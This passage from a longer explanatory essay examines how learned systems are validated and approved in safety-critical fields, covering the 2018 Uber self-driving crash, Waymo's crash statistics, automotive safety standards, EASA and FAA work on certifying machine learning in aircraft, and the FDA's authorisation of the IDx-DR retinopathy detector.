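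Engineers could have examined all five rules without a definition of a pedestrian. For example, they could have required that the software never treat an object as stationary while its measured position is steadily changing, and tested this on recorded drives. According to the NTSB, the braking functions and the path prediction worked as designed, so engineers verifying them against that design would have found nothing wrong. The design itself was unsafe, which makes the crash a failure of validation at least as much as of machine learning.

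The car could still have stopped when the software first labelled Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour, and at that speed it travelled 42 metres in 2.1 seconds.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators per car from two to one, and that the unit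 running the tests had no formal safety plan.

Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

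After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and removed the braking delay. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that when Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software labelled Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is reassuring about that crash, but it is weaker evidence about other situations because the engineers already knew which case they had to fix.

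### A distance rule that engineers can check

Some driving rules are easy to state mathematically. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance, giving way and taking care where something blocks the view. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B).

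Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

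Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 3, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

A run-time monitor can compute this distance many times a second, and engineers can prove that a car that keeps it will not hit the car in front, as long as both cars behave as the formula assumes. Those assumptions need validation, because if the front car hits a parked lorry and stops almost instantly, the last term nearly disappears and the safe gap rises to about 68 metres.

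As with the dosing network, the guarantee fails if the measurements are wrong. If the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second but the sensors report 20, the true safe gap is 54 metres, and a car that keeps a 43-metre gap is 11 metres too close. Uber's software would have given a similar rule for pedestrians bad inputs, because it repeatedly treated a walking woman as a stationary object.

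### How many miles would be enough

A crash is much easier to define than a pedestrian. Engineers can therefore test the whole car by driving it and counting crashes, without specifying what its cameras should recognise. This is difficult because serious crashes are rare.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%:

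1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if none of those trips had involved a fatal crash, the rule of three would have shown only that the rate was below 3 in 50,000 trips, or one fatal crash in about 190,000 miles. The United States has roughly one road death per 92 million miles driven, so a long record on a familiar route provided very little evidence about the risk of killing someone.

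In 2016 the research organisation RAND used the same reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 and multiplying by 100 million gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

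Such tests would take far too long to verify aviation's targets. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered how to show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 340 years for a thousand.

Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Different programs can fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they don't would require just as much testing. The objection also applies to cars. Salay and colleagues recommend using two pedestrian detectors trained on different data, so that a disagreement reveals a possible error. This may well help, but it won't reveal an error when both detectors miss the same person, such as someone in a costume.

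Road testing is more feasible for cars because human drivers set a much lower standard. If cars average 30 miles per hour, the American death rate is about 3 per 10 million hours of driving, some 300 times the rate that Butler and Finelli considered.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has the most evidence of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly RAND's figure. This does not meet RAND's test, which requires a record without deaths, because Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car ran into stopped traffic.

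Less severe outcomes are more common and so give firmer results. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The rates are per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
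| Airbag opened in the Waymo car, or in the human driver's | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with so few crashes, because the upper 95% limit on Waymo's rate, 0.03 per million miles, is about a seventh of the human rate.

Nobody can state exactly what Waymo's cars recognise as a pedestrian, but in these cities the whole system injures far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. Injuries fell least, by 48%, in rear-end crashes, where even a careful car can be hit from behind.

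The human figures are estimates. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also adjusts for its cars spending more time in some parts of a city than others, and excludes motorways from the human figures. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison is possible.

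An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a body funded by American insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figures show no such exception for injuries, which were 84% less frequent there.

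All these results apply to Waymo's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its cars are meant to work. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in this data drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record is therefore weak evidence about how Waymo's cars would perform on a snowy country lane, and no evidence about another company's cars.

### Software updates

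The 271.3 million miles were also driven by many versions of the software. The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, and an update can change that probability, so on the strictest view the count restarts with each new version.

Waymo's cars had covered just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and were adding about 17 million a month. If the company replaced its software every month and restarted the count, a month without a serious injury would put the upper limit on the serious-injury rate at 3/17, or 0.18 per million miles. That is just below the human rate of 0.21, and a single serious crash would raise the limit well above that. To reach RAND's 275 million miles, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for 16 months.

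Restarting the count is too strict for most updates. A new menu on the passengers' screen should not affect the driving, and a small correction to one manoeuvre leaves most of the old evidence relevant. Retraining a network is more worrying. Salay and colleagues note that training can give a different result even on the same data, and that the new network may differ greatly inside while behaving similarly. Developers can run a new version on recorded drives, as Uber did, and look for cases it handles worse. But the recordings show how other road users reacted to the old version, so if the new one steers or brakes differently, engineers have to simulate how they would have reacted.

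Someone who accepts the earlier miles as evidence is therefore also relying on the company's process for making changes. An assessor can examine that process before the new version has driven any miles.

### What approval now asks for

Driving data arrive too late to inform the decision to let a car onto the road. Waymo describes its crash figures as retrospective and uses a safety case to judge whether its software is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Car standards have also moved toward using safety cases.

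ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without one, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a person in a costume. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them, and requires developers to reduce the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. Tambon and colleagues objected in 2021 that the preliminary version offered no strict criteria for typical machine-learning problems, such as inputs unlike the training data.

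ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in cars. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and to argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Salay and Czarnecki made a similar proposal in 2018. They wanted written requirements for training data, with more examples of the situations in which an error would be most dangerous. An engineer can check such requirements, for example by counting the images that show wheelchair users at night, even though nobody can specify how every wheelchair user looks. The count does not establish that the trained network recognises them.

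UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the argument must cover, requires an independent assessment, and has the company track measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the cars are in use. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no design. An assessor should question assumptions like Uber's rule about crosswalks. The standard's effectiveness depends heavily on the assessor, because a well-organised argument can still leave out an important situation.

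These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety rules, and the federal government has no general approval process for automated driving. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended that companies testing automated driving systems be required to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and that the federal road-safety agency evaluate them. That agency does require companies to report crashes, and Waymo's comparison uses those reports.

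Europe, Japan and many other countries instead approve each type of vehicle before sale, often under shared United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it.

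A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving. A working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which planned to vote in June. On that timetable, the regulation would take effect around the start of 2027. Manufacturers would need a safety case and a safety management system, which authorities would audit and supplement with tests on tracks and public roads. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their cars in use and report safety problems. UN Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects anything the approval covers and, if it does, to return to the authority before releasing it.

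## Aviation regulators: which learned systems they will approve

Whether aviation regulators can approve a learned system depends on how much harm its failure could do. The American and European regulators, the FAA and EASA, are both prepared to consider learned systems whose failure pilots could normally cope with. There is no agreed way to approve one whose failure could directly kill people. Aviation is a strong test of Premise 4, that safety-critical uses require rule-based verification and regulators therefore cannot approve learned systems for them, because aviation developers have traced code to written requirements for decades.

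### Why the existing standards did not fit

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in America and Europe, set up a joint committee on AI. The committee first compared the existing standards with the way engineers build learned systems. SAE International published the result in 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, usually called the Statement of Concerns.

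The committee later summarised the problem for the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Developers of learned systems start from data instead of written requirements, and people cannot directly understand the resulting design or trace its details back to a function.

According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the Statement of Concerns also warns that gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, which conventional methods are poor at predicting or detecting. Another concern is that conventional equipment connected to a neural network must cope with answers that are right only most of the time.

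This is largely an official version of premises 2 and 3, but it shows more exactly where the specification is missing. For a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft, engineers can write a requirement for the whole system, such as detecting 95% of light aircraft within two miles in daylight. They cannot write the more detailed requirements that would normally come next, because those would have to specify which pixels show an aircraft. The committee therefore set out to write a standard for this missing layer, leaving the system-level standards above it and the software and hardware standards below it unchanged.

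### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The new standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. Its central idea is learning assurance, in which developers carry out planned activities to find and correct errors in the data and training. These activities are meant to show that the learned part meets its requirements and will also work on new and slightly altered inputs. EASA developed much of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera-based traffic detection.

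Developers apply learning assurance to a machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. In the traffic-detection example, the constituent would include the code that crops and brightens each image before it reaches the network. Changing that code could alter the output as much as changing the network's weights.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to code, and the right side runs up through tests of progressively larger parts. Learning assurance adds another V for the learned part, which makes a W:

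1. Derive requirements for the constituent from the system's requirements, and state its operational design domain.
2. Collect and label data, and keep some of it aside for testing.
3. Train the model offline and record how.
4. Test the trained model on data that it has not seen.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and check that it still behaves as it did after training.
6. Test the whole system against its original requirements.

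These steps involve quite different kinds of check, and only some of them help with the missing specification:

| What engineers check | Against what | Does this replace the missing specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the constituent | System requirements and safety assessment | Partly. They can set how often answers must be right, but not which answer is right for every input. |
| Data | Written data requirements and the operational design domain | Partly. Each correct label gives the right answer for one example. |
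| Training records | The planned training process | No. They help an auditor to trace a fault to its cause. |
| Errors on unseen data | Required performance | No. They show how often the model is likely to be wrong. |
| Effect of noise and small input changes | A stated limit | Partly. Robustness is a partial specification. |
| Software on the aircraft's computer | The trained model | It is no longer missing. The trained model gives the expected output for every input. |

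Step 5 is therefore close to conventional verification. Engineers can run any input through both versions and compare the results, which may reveal rounding errors or faults in the conversion. The comparison can't reveal errors in the trained model itself, because if that model classifies a bird as an aircraft, a perfect copy will too.

The data requirements largely take the place of the written requirements used in conventional software. EASA expects developers to check that the labels are correct and that the data have no critical gaps. Engineers can look for a gap only if someone has realised that the missing condition, such as haze or snow, matters. In 2020 AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, listed basic questions for certification, including how to determine whether a training set is correct and complete. In slides for NASA, Neogi (2023) asked whether engineers could extract an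 actionable specification from a dataset. If they could, premise 2 would be much weaker, but premise 3 implies that they cannot do so from the examples alone.

### Putting a number on unseen inputs

EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to assess it. A simple bound for a finished model comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. With probability at least 1 − δ,

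true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent test examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose a traffic detector gives the wrong answer on 2% of 10,000 test images, and δ is 5%. The last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 3.2%. Halving that term would take four times as many images.

If the detector made no errors, the rule of three would give a tighter limit of 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million independent images without an error. The method is therefore practical for modest targets but not for aviation's strictest one, which allows no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

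The images must also come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and they must be independent, which successive video frames are not. Other bounds use the training data and a measure of the model's complexity, but they are often too loose to be useful for large networks. EASA has supported research on the problem through MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA, the project aimed to identify concrete ways for applicants to comply with learning assurance.

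A generalisation bound is a more disciplined form of the statistical argument that Goodloe concedes, with the same limits.

### The cruise-level network

The FAA began with a much easier case. Collins Aerospace makes a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitudes for a flight. The best altitude generally changes along the way, because the aircraft becomes lighter as it burns fuel and the winds vary with height. A conventional algorithm can calculate these altitudes but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

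Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told an industry panel that the network was not a new capability and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The function only gives advice, which the pilot can choose not to follow, so it was assigned to level D, one step above software with no effect on safety.

The FAA deals with unusual features through issue papers, in which it and the applicant settle how a particular project will show that it meets the regulations. Collins started by submitting a description of three things:

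- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and the criteria for the advisory function

After more than a year of work, the FAA and Collins agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The agreement settles what evidence Collins must provide, but it does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report how accurate the network is or how many errors the FAA would tolerate.

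The network had to meet the level D requirements in full, even though it was only one component of a larger piece of software. Until the FAA has more experience with learned components, it expects them to meet the same safety benchmarks as conventional components that do the same job.

Collins could use the algorithm that the network replaced as an actionable specification, much like the ACAS Xu table, because the algorithm can calculate a recommended altitude for any valid input. Engineers can use it to generate as many test cases as they want, with the expected answer for each. The developer of a traffic camera has no such algorithm. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the FAA will accept a neural network, but weak evidence that it will accept one without a specification.

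Level D also avoids most of the conflict with DO-178C. The standard has 71 objectives at level A and 62 at level C, but only 26 at level D. Developers must test level D software against its high-level requirements. Only from level C upward must they also check the code against low-level requirements and measure how much of it the tests reach. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) therefore argues that learned software can meet the level D objectives, despite major incompatibilities between training and conventional development. At level C, the lack of low-level requirements becomes an obstacle, so developers need something like ED-324.

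### The ceiling at level C

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the ED-324 committee did not agree on guidance for levels A and B, so the first edition goes no higher than level C. If the safety assessment assigns a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. The standard also covers only supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and the model must not change once it is in use.

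EASA has set the same limits for its first approvals and will accept only applications in which no learned component is at level A or B. A level C failure might greatly increase the crew's workload or slightly injure someone. A level B failure could seriously injure or kill a few people, and a level A failure could destroy the aircraft.

A network's assurance level depends on how people use it as well as what it computes. A camera that helps a pilot spot other aircraft may be at level C, because the pilot is still looking out of the window. Daedalean is seeking approval at this level for its traffic-detection systems, according to AIN (2025). If the same network were the only protection against collisions on a pilotless aircraft, its failure could be catastrophic, and the required level would exceed the ceiling.

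EASA has a separate scale for how much authority an AI system has. At AI level 1 the system assists a person, at AI level 2 it can make decisions or act under human oversight, and at AI level 3 it operates with little or no human involvement. A system with little authority may still need a high design assurance level. An instrument that only displays altitude has no authority to act, but a wrong reading could cause a crash if the pilot is flying in cloud and has no other source of altitude.

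Both agencies are starting with models that are frozen before use. Ford emphasises that such a model always gives the same output for the same input. Freezing makes testing meaningful because the aircraft carries the model that engineers tested, although that model can still give the same wrong output every time it receives a particular input.

Engineers might try to stay below the ceiling by adding a run-time monitor, as Cofer did for the taxiing aircraft. They would have to show that the monitor contains the danger, since EASA does not lower a network's level merely for being part of a larger system. AVSI's 2020 list included the question of whether such monitors can work for all learned systems.

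### Safety expectations above and below the ceiling

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The agency uses the ceiling to uphold this for the most dangerous functions. It excludes a system if it does not trust the available evidence, instead of accepting weaker evidence.

The statement is harder to assess at level C and below. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe learning assurance as an attempt to match the confidence that the conventional process provides, but nobody has yet shown that it does. A conventional level C program has requirements that reviewers can trace to the code, while a learned one has checked data and an estimated error rate. Aviation has no substantial service record for comparing the results of these two kinds of evidence.

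A ceiling can also exclude systems that would save lives. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications enable safety improvements that conventional methods cannot. A learned system might prevent many more accidents than it caused and still be excluded because one of its failures could be catastrophic. For cars, a regulator can use crash rates to weigh this trade-off. Airliner accidents are so rare that a similar comparison would take far longer, and aircraft would have to fly with the system before anyone could make it.

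The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that regulators must certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they process information. Taken literally, this criterion would exclude most neural networks from aircraft at every level.

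EASA is more permissive. Where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, it expects additional safety measures but does not necessarily refuse approval. It does require a degree of explainability, so that engineers can investigate faults and pilots can interpret the system's advice. For example, a traffic detector might mark the part of the image that triggered a warning, which could help a pilot notice that the detector has reacted to a smudge on the lens. This would be much less useful when the detector has missed an aircraft, because there would be no warning to explain.

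### Judging the process or the finished model

The two agencies differ more over the evidence they want. EASA began by writing general guidance, and much of it concerns how developers manage data and training. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. It has objected that ED-324 concentrates on the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

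- precision: how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour: what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside
- expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model is in use
- level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation is
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes
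- data completeness: whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

There is good reason to examine the finished model, because an audit of the training data may not reveal whether the model is safe. The motorway networks of Cheng and colleagues all learned from the same data, so auditing that data could not have distinguished the safe networks from the unsafe ones. Cofer (2023) describes how engineers used the solver Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

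Testing the finished model is not enough either, because the result depends on the test data. Someone has to check that the labels are right and that no test images were also used for training, which requires evidence about the process. EASA and the FAA differ less in practice than in what they emphasize. EASA requires tests of the finished model on independent data, and the FAA examined how Collins had trained its network.

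Data completeness is the hardest item on the FAA's list. The inputs to an altitude calculation are quantities such as weight and temperature, so engineers can divide their ranges into small steps and check that the data cover them. They cannot do this for every image a camera might take of the sky. The FAA's list therefore suits networks like Collins's much better than networks for perception.

The ED-324 committee also views the finished model statistically. It told the FAA that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable only if the thresholds distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. A detector that finds 95% of all aircraft could still miss a large share of those on a collision course, which are hard to spot because they barely move across the image. A separate requirement for these aircraft would expose the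 problem if the test data contained enough of them.

Neither agency's approach is rule-based verification in the old sense. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The regulations leave room for other approaches. According to Evans's report on the panel, Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, said that the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator" means an applicant can get a new technology approved by demonstrating that it is safe. The difficulty at levels A and B is agreeing on what would demonstrate safety.

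Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that because the agencies disagree, manufacturers may have to prepare separate evidence for each, which could make some learned systems too expensive to bring to market. They recommend joint pilot projects and a common standard.

### Drafts and delays up to December 2026

That common standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information, example applications and an analysis of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) are due in mid-2027.

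EASA's rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general specifications on AI in aviation that also responds to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

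In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper for consultation, with comments due by 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and AI level 3, including operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). However, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at AI level 2 before 2035. He gave 2050 as the expected date for systems whose decisions people cannot override.

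In the same month, the FAA published a research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI and more research on real-time monitoring. The research ran from 2021 to 2024, so the report is better evidence of why the agencies started this work than of how much progress they have made.

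Predictions of the first European approvals have repeatedly proved too optimistic. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval for its traffic detector by early 2025. In June of that year the company was still working towards it with both agencies. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois suggested in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system to warn pilots of a runway overrun might be approved first, followed by traffic detection. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists its guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved system, and no approval appears to have been announced since.

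Researchers are nevertheless studying how to go beyond level C. In July 2026 the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by GE researchers that uses the Overarching Properties, which require developers to define the system's intended behaviour. This is easier for runway alignment than for object recognition because engineers can measure the aircraft's position, as with TaxiNet. The study is not an approval of any system, and the ceiling remains at level C.

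## Medical AI: approval on clinical evidence

Medicine is a safety-critical field that has never depended on complete specifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs mainly on the results of clinical trials, and manufacturers don't have to explain fully how a drug works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, although its mechanism is still uncertain. The agency has also authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that contain AI, including many image classifiers. Premise 4 therefore looks much weaker in medicine than in aviation.

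Researchers can test whether a drug works without knowing how it works, because they can randomise the trial. They assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so any large difference in how the groups fare is probably due to the drug. Researchers can judge a neural network by its results in much the same way, because they can count its errors without understanding its weights.

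A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but developers can retrain a network every month, and a hospital that buys a new camera changes the network's inputs. Software is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can run a new version on stored images from an old trial, whereas a new drug needs a new trial.

### A device that detects diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and early treatment can often save a patient's sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which the University of Iowa (2018) describes as the first medical device to use AI to detect the condition autonomously.

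The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, limits IDx-DR to adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. A clinic worker takes two photographs of each eye. The software then reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that the images are too poor to judge. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

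To measure accuracy, researchers need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. Professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each patient's eyes with a different camera. Three certified readers graded these pictures on an established severity scale without seeing the device's answer, and the majority decided. A patient counted as having the disease at level 35 or above on the scale, or if the centre of the retina was swollen. For each patient, the readers' judgement served in place of the missing specification.

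The study enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites, and 819 of them had both a usable result from the device and a reference grading.

| Measure | Meaning | Result | 95% interval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the device detected | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 81.9–92.9% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | Share of people without it whom the device cleared | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 86.9–93.1% | 82.5% |

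The measured sensitivity passed the threshold, but the interval extends below it, so the true figure could be 83%. Another 35 people had no completed reference grading. If all of them had the disease, the sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

How much a patient should trust a positive result also depends on how common the disease is. The study deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar, and about 24% of those analysed had the disease. At that rate, 73% of the positive results were correct. If 100 of 1,000 people tested at a clinic had the disease, the device would give about 87 correct positive results and 94 false ones.

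The FDA accepted a device that misses one case in eight after weighing its probable benefits against its probable risks, though that miss rate would be far too high for aviation's strictest standards. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. A missed case is worse, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so the FDA expects repeat screening to give further chances to find it.

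Repeat screening would help little if the device kept making the same mistake. In a separate test, 24 people each went through the imaging ten times, and the device gave 23 of them the same answer every time. If it misses a patient today, it would probably miss them again tomorrow. The FDA's argument therefore depends on the disease becoming easier to detect as it gets worse. The study supports this, because IDx-DR detected the disease in every participant at level 43 or above on the severity scale.

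### What the FDA still required of the software

FDA required conventional software verification as well as the clinical study. Its *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* lists ten kinds of software document, including a hazard analysis, requirement specifications, design specifications, a traceability record and a list of unresolved faults. The company also had to supply test protocols with pass/fail criteria for individual units of code, their integration and the whole system.

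These checks suit most of the product. IDx-DR includes a program that uploads the photographs, a server that handles requests and a database of customer records. Engineers can write requirements for all of these, such as "never attach one patient's result to another patient's record", and trace them to code and tests. They can also require that each image be at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. But they cannot write a requirement that determines which images show retinopathy, so the evidence for that part has to come from the clinical study.

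The FDA turned this combination into a rule for all later devices of the same type. The rule appears in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It requires software verification and validation based on a hazard analysis, as well as clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, with a confidence interval for every performance figure. Developers must also measure how much results vary between users and between cameras, and train the people who take the pictures.

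### Approving updates in advance

IDx also had to submit a protocol stating how large a change to the device would require a new application. Two later updates involved such applications. In 2021 the FDA cleared a version with a new user interface based on software verification and usability tests, without new clinical data, according to Innolitics. The 2022 update changed the algorithm, and the company tested it on stored images from 850 participants in the original study. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives a sensitivity of 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the original, and a specificity of 90.1%, compared with 89.5%. Slightly fewer patients received a usable result from the updated version.

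Retesting on the same patients compares two versions fairly, but the results become less reliable if developers reuse those patients often. If they train twenty versions and release the one with the highest score, that score may be partly due to luck, and they need to test the version on new patients to find out.

With a predetermined change control plan, a developer can make planned changes to a device without a new application for each one. The developer describes the changes, states how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The FDA reviews this plan together with the original device. Suppose a company sells software that measures the heart on ultrasound scans, and expects hospitals to buy a new brand of scanner. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software's neural network on scans from that brand and release the new version if its average error is no more than 5% on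 scans from 300 new patients and no larger than before on scans from the old scanners. The plan would not cover the release of a version that fails these tests or measures a different organ.

The FDA includes predetermined change control plans in its definitions of some types of device. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* covers software that measures features in medical images and whose design specifications include the planned modifications.

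Software updates make it unclear how much of Waymo's old driving record still applies. The plan partly solves this problem for the FDA by specifying what new evidence each version needs. But the FDA approves later versions before they exist, so patients depend on the acceptance test being good enough. A test that measures only average error would pass a version that had improved on common cases but become worse on rare ones.

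### More than 1,600 devices, few of them tested on outcomes

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). None of the listed devices uses generative AI, which produces text or images.

Most of these devices had an easier route to market than IDx-DR. Mesko counts 1,553 that used the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Another 40 used IDx-DR's route, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only 21 went through premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

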